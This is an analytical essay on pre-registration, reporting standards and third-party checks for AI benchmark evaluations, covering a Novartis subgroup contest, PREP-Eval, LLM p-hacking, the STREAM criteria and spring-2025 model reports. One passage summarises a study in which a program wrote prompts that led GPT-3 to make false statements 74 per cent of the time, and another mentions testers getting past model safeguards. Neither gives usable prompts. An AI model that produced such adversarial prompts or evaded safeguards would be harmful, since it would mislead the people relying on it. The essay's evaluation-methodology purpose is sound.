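Vaccaro cites evidence that registered psychology studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than unregistered ones. But van den Akker and colleagues found no such difference when they compared registered studies with similar unregistered ones. Neither kind of comparison can show that registration causes a difference, because researchers choose whether to register, and careful researchers may do so more often. Psychologists who have checked papers against their registered plans have also found many undisclosed departures.

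A causal answer would need an experiment in which chance decided which studies had to register. None of these comparisons has that design.

### Subgroups named before a new trial

*Predicting subgroup treatment effects for a new study* (Bornkamp, Zaoli and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest at the drug company Novartis that tested whether people can correctly predict which subgroup of patients will benefit more from a drug. Teams of staff received data on 2,148 patients from four trials of Cosentyx, a drug for psoriatic arthritis (a disease of the joints and skin). The data included about 100 measurements taken before treatment. Each team had to name a subgroup that would benefit more than the rest, predict the size of the benefit, and state how uncertain the prediction was. The organisers then tested these subgroups on a fifth trial, which had about 190 patients in each arm. Of 30 registered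 teams, 22 submitted a complete entry.

The rules closed several gaps that a vague plan leaves open. Each team had to define its subgroup in one line of code of at most 100 characters, such as one that selects patients under 40 with a high level of an inflammation marker. The fifth trial was still running when the organisers chose it, and the teams never had access to its data. In two practice rounds, they learned only how many of its patients fell into their subgroup.

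The organisers also thought about how to score the entries. Ranking teams by the benefit observed in their subgroup would have rewarded tiny subgroups, whose results vary widely by luck. The first score was therefore the difference in benefit between the subgroup and everyone else, divided by its standard error. The second score judged the prediction:

Score = −½ log(2π) − log σ − ½ ((observed − predicted)/σ)²

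Here σ is the team's stated uncertainty. Suppose two teams predict that the drug will help an extra 30 per cent of patients, and the trial finds 20 per cent. The team that stated an uncertainty of 5 points scores 0.08, and the team that stated 10 points scores 0.88. If the trial had found exactly 30 per cent, the more confident team would have won by 2.08 to 1.38. Teams therefore did best by stating their uncertainty honestly. Evaluators of AI models could borrow this rule by asking developers to register a predicted score for each subgroup.

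The contest did not measure the effect of naming subgroups first, because no team chose its subgroup after seeing the fifth trial. Its winner may also have succeeded by chance. Even if none of the 22 subgroups really differed from other patients, we would expect about one to pass a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level.

### PREP-Eval's six phases

AI conferences and journals do not require pre-registration. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, held workshops on it in 2020 and 2021, but these attracted few papers compared with the main event (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams). Carro, Burnell and colleagues have since proposed *PREP-Eval*, a detailed protocol for pre-registering AI evaluations, modelled on one that data analysts have used since the 1990s.

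| Phase | What the evaluator does | Role of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | States the purpose, the system to test and what would count as success | Part of the plan |
| 2. Evaluation design | Chooses and justifies the tests, the measures and the analysis | Part of the plan |
| 3. Project plan | Sets out stages and resources | Evaluator deposits the plan |
| 4. Data collection | Runs pilots and then the full test, and cleans the data | Evaluator records changes |
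| 5. Data analysis | Explores the data, then carries out the planned analysis | Evaluator records changes |
| 6. Conclusions and review | Draws conclusions and files a final report | Report explains every deviation |

By the end of phase 3, the evaluator has committed to the tests, measures, statistical methods and criteria for success. The evaluator files the plan in a repository that records the date, leaving out sensitive details such as team members' names. The evaluator can make the plan public or show it only to a review board or a trusted outside body. If the plan is private, only those who can see it can check that the report matches it, and everyone else has to take their word for it.

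Carro and colleagues accept deviations from a pre-registered plan as long as the final report explains them. They also suggest keeping every version of the plan in a system such as GitHub, so readers can follow the changes.

PREP-Eval leaves evaluators a lot of room to change their plans after registration, in two phases. In phase 4, they run pilots and may adjust the protocol in response. In phase 5, they first look at the results, and may then revise the analysis and set rules for excluding tasks. Heron's developer could see the poor contract scores, exclude contracts for some plausible reason, record the change and still comply with PREP-Eval. Readers could discount the higher score, but only if the developer honestly reported what it had seen before making the change.

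PREP-Eval also doesn't require the evaluator to name subgroups in advance. The phase 5 checklist includes reporting results by domain or difficulty, for example, but the phase 2 checklist doesn't include specifying these breakdowns. Heron's developer could therefore register only the overall score and choose the groups later. One worked example, which compares two face recognition systems, does name race, gender and age in its objectives as the features by which to divide people. Requiring evaluators to name the subgroups and list the items in each would be a small addition to phase 2.

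PREP-Eval comes with six use cases. Five apply the protocol to existing studies, and the sixth, a face recognition comparison, is hypothetical. Three go through all six phases, and three stop at registration. The cases are a reasonable test of whether the protocol's headings fit different kinds of evaluation, from customer service to fairness, but they can't show whether registration changes what evaluators do or report, because nobody used PREP-Eval to register a plan before running the test.

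The first case is an earlier study in which researchers trained a program to write prompts that lead GPT-3, an old language model, to make false statements. The share of false statements rose from 30 per cent with ordinary prompts to 74 per cent with the program's prompts. The PREP-Eval version lists a target of more than 70 per cent and counts it as achieved. But Carro and colleagues filled in the protocol after the study was published, so the entry is no evidence that the researchers would have named that target beforehand. The study also used only 100 prompts, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 65 to 83 per cent, so the true share could well be below 70. Carro and colleagues do point out that the study gave no measure of uncertainty and no results by topic. PREP-Eval therefore seems useful as a checklist for auditors, even when it is filled in too late to constrain the evaluator.

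The protocol's creators do not recommend it for very short timelines, purely exploratory work or routine tests with settled methods. The exception for short timelines may matter for frontier models, since evaluators often have little time with a new model before release.

The UK's AISI already registers plans for some of its own work. According to Carro and colleagues, AISI said in 2024 that this speeds up its evaluations while maintaining quality, but gave few details of how to do it. AISI's claim is about efficiency, and outsiders would need both the plans and the results to judge whether registration has made its findings more reliable.

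*When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (Lu, Zhu and Li, 2026) is a registered audit that kept the models' answers fixed and varied how they were scored. In one case, a new answer key turned a clear difference between two methods into a near-tie. The log contains 147 time-stamped amendments, and the paper keeps the registered predictions that failed. Lu, Zhu and Li also state that they built their main scoring method, and chose the margin for treating two methods as equivalent, after freezing the plan. This is honest reporting, but a plan with 147 amendments restrains researchers less than the word "registered" suggests, so readers have to check whether each result was planned in advance.

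### Registering for a model that does not yet exist

Registration works best when the data do not exist yet, as in the Novartis contest. A released AI model can answer any test within minutes, so researchers can look at its results before writing a plan. To avoid this, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that researchers finalize their method using current models, register it with a rule for which future models qualify, and run it on the first qualifying model released.

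The proposal is for researchers who use language models as instruments, for example to sort texts into categories. These researchers can p-hack, or adjust an analysis until it gives the result they want. Thomas and colleagues tested their idea on two questions with known answers. For the first, they asked a model which of 100 peer reviews were written by AI. All the reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the right answer was none. For the second, they gave a model 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and asked which day had fewer calories. The second day was lower in about half the pairs, so any claim that people ate less on the second day would be false.

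They put both questions to 14 existing models in 11 configurations, which differed in prompt wording, randomness settings and whether the model got one item or ten at a time. They registered the method on 25 March 2026 and later ran it on six models released after that date. A combination of model and configuration counted as a successful hack if the false result crossed a set threshold. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the paper's full results.

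| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 0% | 50% |
| Threshold for a hack | 3% | 53% |
| Successful hacks | 23 | 44 |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| Chance of a hack if the configuration hacked the previous model | 26% | 27% |
| Chance of a hack if it did not | 10% | 24% |

The paper's main result is that about three quarters of the hacks failed on the next model. But for the food diaries, a configuration that had worked on one model was hardly more likely to work on the next than one that had failed on the first. Most of the 44 food-diary hacks were probably luck. A model guessing at random would score at least 53 out of 100 about 31 per cent of the time, and only two of the 44 reached the 59 per cent needed to pass an ordinary significance test. Testing on new diaries might have exposed these hacks just as well as testing on a new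 model did. Thomas and colleagues included a control of this kind when they tested whether their method still detects true effects, but not in their main figures.

The peer reviews are better evidence that some hacks exploit a weakness that several models share, because a previous success there raised the chance of another. Some configurations may also have exploited a shared weakness with the food diaries. The configuration that showed the model a few worked examples succeeded eight times, and in five of those cases it also worked on the next model. Waiting for a new model gives little protection against this kind of bias.

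The registered part of the study was small. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days after registration. Seven hacks had worked on GPT 5.4, the last model before that date, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for that failure rate is 42 to almost 100 per cent. The paper discloses in a footnote that using GPT 5.4 departed slightly from the plan, because the model was so new that the registration did not list it among the earlier models. This makes little difference, since all five hacks that had worked on its predecessor, GPT 5.3, also failed on Grok 4.20.

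Five hacks worked on Grok 4.20, and four of them had not worked on GPT 5.4. Without pre-registration, a researcher could have waited for the model, tried all the configurations and published any of the five. The other five new models were follow-ups, and three of them could be hacked in at least one way.

Researchers who registered on a random day in the study period would have waited a median of about ten days for the next eligible model. Testing on the next model detected true effects about as often as measuring a second time with the original model.

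The main weakness of pre-registration for benchmark scores is that a model can exist long before its release. Outside researchers can't run it during that time, but its developer and any evaluator with early access can, so they could see its scores before registering a plan. To rule this out, a developer would have to register its plan before it had a working version of the model. Even then, it could infer a lot from the previous model's scores about which tasks the new one is likely to solve.

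### Cheap secret trial runs

Vaccaro discusses an objection from Horton and colleagues (2023), who doubted that registration has much point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Registration suits expensive studies because researchers can rarely afford to run one in secret first. When a test is cheap, an AI evaluator can run it, look at the results, register a plan that fits them, and then run it again as the official test.

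The guessing model from earlier averages 79 per cent on the best of its 20 categories. Its developer could find that category in a secret run, register it and test the model again on the same ten tasks. If each task has an 80 per cent chance of giving the same result as before, the official score will average 67 per cent. On ten new tasks, the average would be 50 per cent.

Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make registration more necessary. She simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. Depending on the model, the prompt and the treatment of outliers, the results ranged from strong anchoring to the opposite effect. She adds that medical researchers now widely register reviews of existing studies, although anyone can reanalyse those studies at almost no cost. These are good reasons to want a safeguard,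 but they do not show that registration can be one when researchers keep their trial runs secret.

The objection is weaker for expensive tests. A full rehearsal of ARC Prize's twelve Astra runs would have cost about another $359,000. But a developer could rehearse on a few of the tasks, and multiple-choice tests cost very little to run.

One remedy is to make evaluators disclose their pilot runs. Vaccaro's template requires researchers to report how many prompts they tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. They must also confirm that data collection has not begun. Trying fifteen prompts is legitimate, and readers who know about it can allow for it. Vaccaro concedes that researchers can lie, but a false statement is riskier than silence because a colleague could expose it or a log could leak.

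Carro and colleagues suggest that outside feedback on the plan can also help. If a reviewer demands even a minor change, the results of the secret run no longer match the registered test. In a study with human participants, this could waste months of work. An AI evaluator can just rerun the test, so the change removes the benefit of a lucky first run only if it affects the tasks themselves.

Evaluators could also register many plans in private and mention only the one that succeeded. Six configurations had hacked GPT 5.4 on the food diaries, and one of them worked again on Grok 4.20. A researcher who had registered all six in separate plans could have published that one as a confirmed prediction. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted, the registry they used, blocks near-duplicate plans, and that another large registry makes plans public after a set period. Someone could still evade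 both measures by spreading different plans across several registries and publishing before the unreported plans became public.

The most reliable remedy is for a third party to hold both the plan and something the evaluator needs to run the test. This could be the test items, as with the patient data in the Novartis contest. For an outside evaluator, it could also be access to the model, which lets the third party count the runs. Each test needs new items, because a developer that has seen the items can practice on them, and the third party must not depend on the developer for its income. This arrangement is slower and more expensive than filling in a template. But when a developer tests its own model, having a third party hold the items is the only one of these remedies that still works if the developer lies about its trial runs.

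## What reporting standards ask for and what reports disclose

When a developer holds the test items, runs the test and writes up the results, outsiders can judge the score only by what the report discloses. Several groups have therefore listed what an evaluation report should contain. Their lists cover confidence intervals and test set-ups fairly well, but they cover discarded runs and subgroups chosen after the test much less thoroughly.

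### Who sets the standards

The most detailed list of reporting criteria is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025). Its 28 criteria cover benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Most of the group work at METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio or the research centre GovAI, and the group consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. Developers do not have to follow STREAM.

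NIST's draft guidance, AI 800-2, is also voluntary and covers automated benchmark tests of language models in general. NIST published it in January 2026, took comments until 31 March and had not issued a final version by the autumn.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) published its best-practice document in July 2026. The document builds on the NIST draft and is meant for outside evaluators, not developers. It is not binding and does not cover how to interpret results.

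The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, has more legal weight. Signing it is voluntary, but it is a recognised way for developers to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. According to NAAIMES, Appendix 3 of the Code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result is sound for the test as run), external validity (it carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility.

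| Document | Uncertainty | Set-up | Items included or excluded | Subgroup results | Pre-registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Interval or standard error, and number of runs | Model version, safeguards, prompts, tools, compute limits, results under other conditions | Number of items, and changes to the benchmark's usual method | No criterion | State whether the interpretation was registered |
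| NIST draft | Confidence intervals or standard errors | Document the settings | Consider publishing item-level results | Readers could form groups from item-level results | Document the aim and intended use at the start |
| NAAIMES | Standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals | Record the settings tried and discarded, with reasons | Document how the items were split, and why | Measure "sub-components" separately | Glossary calls it best practice |
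| EU Code, Appendix 3 | Through internal validity | Through reproducibility | Through external validity | Not among its three requirements | Not among its three requirements |

The entries for the NIST draft come from two accounts of it. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) describes the draft's advice on uncertainty and on stating aims. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's advice on settings and item-level results.

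### The wording on subgroups

NAAIMES comes closest to a rule on subgroups. It says evaluators should find out whether what they are measuring has "sub-components and ensure they are measured separately", or at least measure it in a way that does not mix them up with the target skill. This advice is in the section on defining what to measure, so an evaluator who follows it will separate the parts before testing. An evaluator of Heron, the invented office model, might well treat contracts as a separate skill and discover Heron's weakness there. But NAAIMES does not ask evaluators to list the items in each part or publish every part's score, so an evaluator could measure all three of Heron's subgroups and report only the scores for spreadsheets and letters.

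The NIST draft advises evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". Readers could use item-level results to form their own groups, but the draft leaves evaluators to decide whether to report them.

The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and ask for each task's results across repeated runs. They argue that two AI agents with the same 70 per cent success rate can differ greatly in usefulness. Suppose one agent always solves the same 70 tasks out of 100, and the other has a 70 per cent chance of solving each task. If both attempt all the tasks five times, the first solves 70 tasks in all five runs, while the second does so for only about 17. Users can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but they cannot predict when the second will fail. The researchers are promoting their own reliability measure, which they tried on 14 models, but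 this example doesn't depend on it.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a standard format for recording evaluation results, based on 52 papers and 12 interviews. The format arranges results in a hierarchy of five levels, one of which is the "split", or named part of a benchmark. Giving split results a standard place makes them easier to find and compare. However, the format is voluntary, and developers who use it can still leave out split results.

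### Keeping records and publishing them

NAAIMES has strict advice on record keeping. Evaluators should keep full logs of every run, label each run as a trial or an official test, and note which settings they tried and why they discarded some. An auditor could use these records to check for selective reporting. But the advice mostly covers records, so an evaluator could follow all of it and still publish a single score.

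Its glossary has an unusually strong definition of pre-registration, which says evaluators should review and approve both the planned experiments and "draft reports of results" before they get access to the model. A report drafted that early would have tables with blanks for the scores, so anyone comparing it with the final report would notice if an evaluator had removed a row. But the main text, which takes evaluators through a test step by step, has no step for pre-registration, so they could easily miss the definition.

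Some safeguards also make results less precise. NAAIMES suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the items to tune prompts and settings, and keeping the other 20 to 30 per cent for the reported score. On a benchmark the size of GPQA-Diamond (198 items), that leaves 40 to 59 items for the score. At a score of 85 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would widen from plus or minus 5 points to plus or minus 9 to 11 points, and a breakdown by subject would have very few items per subject. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that large benchmarks need a smaller share for tuning. For small benchmarks, evaluators could tune on items from a similar test instead.

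### How STREAM scores a report

STREAM can also be used to score reports. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirement and one point for meeting its fuller requirement. At most 23 of the 28 criteria apply to a test with one kind of grader, because some criteria cover only grading by people and others only grading by a model. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion that applies.

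STREAM measures the quality of the report, not of the test. A developer could get full marks for clearly describing a badly designed benchmark, but readers could then see what was wrong with it.

Three of the criteria deal with results. The developer must give a suitable summary, such as the mean or the maximum, justify the choice, and include an interval or another measure of uncertainty. It must also report results under other important conditions, such as different safeguards or tools, or state that it didn't test any. McCaslin and colleagues hope that this last criterion will discourage cherry-picking. It probably helps, since a developer that wanted to hide such tests would have to make a false statement rather than just omit them.

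Readers need to know the number of runs to tell whether a maximum score is surprising. In one of the example texts that come with the criteria, an invented model has a mean score of 47.3 per cent over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points and a best score of 68.8 per cent. If the runs differed only by chance, the best of ten would be about 12.6 points above the mean on average, or roughly 60 per cent. The best score is well above that, so luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The example attributes the high score to a more academic prompt, which a cautious evaluator would test again.

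But the rule on the number of runs doesn't cover runs left out of the reported figure. The criterion's heading refers to the runs "conducted", while the detailed rule asks only for the runs "included for the statistics reported". A developer that ran a test ten times and published only the best run could truthfully state that its figure was based on one run. Asking for every run of the test would close this gap.

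STREAM also lets the developer decide which true value the interval refers to. The invented model's interval is 42.1 to 52.5, close to what run-to-run variation alone would give (plus or minus 5.1 points), so it seems to describe performance on these particular questions. Another developer could satisfy the same criterion with a much wider interval that describes performance on questions of this kind in general. NIST calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy, and a short addition to STREAM could require developers to say which one they mean.

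Another example, a table of an invented model's results under different conditions, is harder to interpret. A better harness raises the mean score from 47.3 to 52.6 per cent. In the next row the score reaches 63.7 per cent, but the developer has both raised the compute limit and switched from averaging five runs to taking the best of five. Readers can't tell how much of the last 11 points comes from the extra compute and how much from the more generous scoring rule. Changing one at a time would separate the two effects, but would require another set of runs.

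STREAM has no criterion for reporting subgroup results, but they appear in its examples. The run that scored 68.8 answered seven more questions correctly than average, and the extra correct answers were concentrated in "the two most concerning subject matter categories". That is worth reporting on a test of dangerous capabilities. But the example doesn't give the number of categories, their sizes or their scores, so readers can't judge whether seven answers would often cluster like this by chance. A developer that copied the example would be picking out subgroups after seeing the results, which STREAM's criteria don't penalize.

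### Evidence that would have changed the conclusion

A developer's report on dangerous capabilities usually ends with a judgement, for example that the model is below the developer's threshold for high risk. STREAM requires the developer to state what evidence would have changed that conclusion. If the developer judges the model safe because it did badly on easy tests, the report has to say which results would have put it above the threshold. For full credit, the report also has to state whether the developer registered this interpretation beforehand, in public or with a credible third party.

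In STREAM's example, the invented developer sends its rule to the British and American government institutes before testing. It will raise the model's risk level if at least three of these five conditions hold:

- The model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
- It raises novices' success by at least 30 percentage points.
- Testers get past its safeguards in at least 40 per cent of attempts.
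- Internal tests show a major increase in threat in at least four scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel wants stronger safeguards.

A registered rule prevents the developer from moving the threshold afterwards. Without one, a company whose model beat the experts could dismiss the benchmark as too academic. McCaslin and colleagues let developers change their interpretation when new facts emerge, provided they acknowledge the change.

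A registered rule can still be a bad one. Under the rule in the example, a model could beat the experts on every benchmark and raise novices' success by 50 points, yet keep its lower risk level because it met only two of the five conditions. Publishing the rule would at least let outside experts object to it, most usefully before the test.

The criterion also covers less than full pre-registration would, because it deals with how the developer will interpret the results but not with the items, set-up or subgroups that produce them. A developer could register the five conditions and then test the model with weak prompts. STREAM's elicitation criteria require the developer to describe those prompts, but readers would have to judge whether they were good enough.

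For full credit, the report must state "whether" the developer registered its interpretation, so a developer that truthfully answered "no" could still get full credit. This may be deliberate, since STREAM rewards disclosure, but a high score doesn't show that a developer registered anything.

Another criterion requires the developer to predict how much better the model might perform within three to six months, as people find better prompts and tools. The developer must also predict when a model in the same family might reach an important risk threshold. Outsiders can check these predictions later without access to the developer's records. If a developer repeatedly underestimated the improvement, outsiders would have good reason to think its tests had missed part of what its models could do.

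### Three model reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them marked the report independently, then all three discussed every mark and settled a few disagreements by majority vote. Only one of them did the first marking of the Gemini report, because of time constraints. They sent their marks to the companies and considered any objections before finalising the marks.

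| Report and test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| o3, open-ended questions on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3, long-form questions on biological risks | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4, its best-documented test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, its best-documented tests | 5 of 19 |
| Best mark on each criterion across all reports | 16 of 23 |

The last row shows what a developer could have achieved by copying the best feature of every report. Eight of those 16 criteria were fully met in at least one place. Reed and colleagues see an easy opportunity for improvement, because each practice was already in use somewhere. But the last row is a maximum over many tests, and no single test came close to it.

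No report met any of the other seven criteria, even partly. These included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full, and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic had published a threshold for each benchmark but not how it would combine the results into a judgement, and OpenAI had thresholds that it used internally. Both companies could have come much closer to meeting this last criterion by publishing rules they may already have had.

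The reports also gave different details about similar tests. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models find faults in laboratory work. Only Google reported labelled confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic reported human scores.

OpenAI's report shows how an undiscussed choice of test version can hide a growing capability. On a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, o3 scored 59 per cent, the same as the earlier model o1, so readers could easily conclude that o3 was no better at virology. When SecureBio, which developed the test, later required the models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. The easier version may have been unable to distinguish the two. OpenAI stated which version it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after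 the report, so OpenAI could not have followed it.

Adding human scores can also change how a model's results are interpreted. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. One of these comparisons was unfair to the experts because they had taken a harder version of the test.

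The marks should be read with some caution because all three reviewers had helped write STREAM, and other readers might apply it differently. The developers had published their reports before STREAM existed, so the audit shows what they disclosed unprompted, not whether they would follow a standard. The reviewers also picked reports among the most detailed of their time. Other companies' reports were probably worse, and some companies had not published one for their leading model.

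The sample is also old. Reed and colleagues have the impression that reports have become more detailed over time, but three reports from one season can't show a trend. More recent reporting is mixed. For example, OpenAI disclosed GPT-6 Astra's special harness, but only in a footnote. A fair test of current practice would be to assess the 2026 system cards against the same criteria, preferably using reviewers who had no part in writing them.

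### Larger surveys of benchmarks and results

Some problems begin with the benchmarks. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 of them. They screened articles with a language model, then read the remaining ones by hand. The Decoder reports that very few benchmarks followed good practice in all five areas examined, which included sampling and statistical tests. About 61 per cent tested a combination of skills, and their creators rarely measured each skill separately.

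Dividing the items into groups doesn't solve this problem. If every task in a benchmark requires a model to work out what a customer wants and then write a correctly formatted order, a model that is poor at either step will fail tasks in every group. To show which step is at fault, the benchmark's creator has to include some items that test each skill alone, and write them before anyone runs the test.

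*Evaluation Cards* comes with a collection of 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would give about 3.7 million combinations, so the collection covers less than 3 per cent of them. Most of the missing tests were surely never run, because nobody runs old models on each new benchmark. The collection can show that a result is missing, but outsiders can't tell whether a developer suppressed it unless they know which tests the developer ran.

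### Why developers withhold details

Publishing some details would help attackers. If a report described how testers got past a model's safeguards, attackers could copy the method. A breakdown of scores by subject might also show which steps of making a weapon the model helps with most, so developers have a better reason to withhold subgroup results on a weapons test than on a test of office work. They could publish the scores with neutral labels such as "group A", although experts might guess what the groups were.

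Developers may also want to protect elicitation methods that took time to develop and have commercial value. They avoid publishing test questions because of the risk of contamination. Reed and colleagues reply that publishing a single example question carries much less risk than publishing the whole benchmark, and that a developer can remove sensitive details such as the name of a pathogen.

Lack of time is a more ordinary obstacle. Companies release models quickly, and several internal teams and outside groups may be testing each one at once. A standard template saves some work, which is one reason McCaslin and colleagues provide one.

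Developers may also resist registering firm thresholds because the science of evaluation is young and they may prefer to weigh all the evidence together. Reed and colleagues accept this and ask only for an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk than expected, which the developer could later revise. This is a reasonable compromise, since readers could compare the final judgement with the earlier one and ask for an explanation if they differed.

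None of these reasons justifies leaving out the number of runs, the number of excluded items or a confidence interval, because publishing these figures doesn't help attackers, reveal test questions or give away a valuable method. A developer that keeps proper logs already has them. Publishing the number of runs might embarrass a developer that reported only the best of fifty runs, but readers need that number to interpret the score.

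When details really are dangerous to publish, STREAM recommends showing them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and printing that party's statement in the report. Reed and colleagues treated a withheld detail as disclosed if such a statement covered it. This is a sensible way to protect them, but its value depends on what the third party saw. A statement that elicitation "followed best practice" means little if the developer supplied only a summary of its final set-up. A more useful statement would give the number of set-ups tried and confirm that the third party had examined the logs.

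Readers also can't check a conclusion that relies on unpublished tests. One of STREAM's model answers lists "unreported internal testing" of 12 threat scenarios as important evidence that a fictional AI system did not need a higher risk level. Disclosing that such tests exist is still better than hiding them.

### Who can check a report

Government evaluators already see some models before release. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that NIST's testing centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, and had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Developers often give the centre versions with reduced safeguards, which makes weak elicitation less of a problem. But some testing can take place in classified settings, so outsiders may never see the results.

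The centre has since changed its name to CAISSI and has begun to help create benchmarks. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the centre worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the two keep from developers. Scale has tested about 30 frontier models on it, and the best got roughly 67 per cent right. Because the questions are private and Scale runs the tests, developers can't practise on the questions or choose which runs to publish. Scale is not fully independent of developers, though, because Meta bought a 49 per cent stake in the company in 2025.

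NIST's voluntary model-testing programme also uses secret data. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, it applies the same measures to every model and tells participants how theirs compares with others. But companies that expect a poor result need not enter. If entrants could also keep their results private, the published results would again be selective, so the programme would need to publish every entrant's result.

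Embedded evaluators would work inside the developer. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

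Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, whether or not a developer has signed the Code. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These powers make it the best placed of these bodies to obtain a log of unpublished runs from a developer unwilling to share it.

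Access to a model is not enough to detect selective reporting. Suppose Heron's developer runs DeskBench ten times and publishes only the best score, 69 per cent. An embedded evaluator then reruns the test until it is certain that the true average is 66 per cent. The published score is 1.54 standard deviations above that average, but an honest developer that ran the test only once would get a score at least that high about one time in 16. The evaluator therefore can't accuse the developer of selective reporting based on the reruns alone. With a log listing all ten runs, it could identify the selection in minutes.

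Enough reruns can reveal a pattern of selective reporting. If the developer had published the best of ten runs on each of four benchmarks, its scores would be about 1.54 standard deviations too high on average. Honest single runs on the four benchmarks would average that much too high only about once in a thousand times. To establish the gap, the evaluator would have to rerun all four benchmarks many times with the developer's exact set-up, because otherwise a difference in harness could explain it.

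An evaluator looking for selective reporting needs access to the model, the run logs, the original plan and the list of excluded items. It also needs the right to publish what it finds. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer with that power could block unfavourable reports, so the public would see only favourable ones. An agreement to embed evaluators should therefore let the developer remove dangerous details but not stop publication, and should require the published report to mark each removal.
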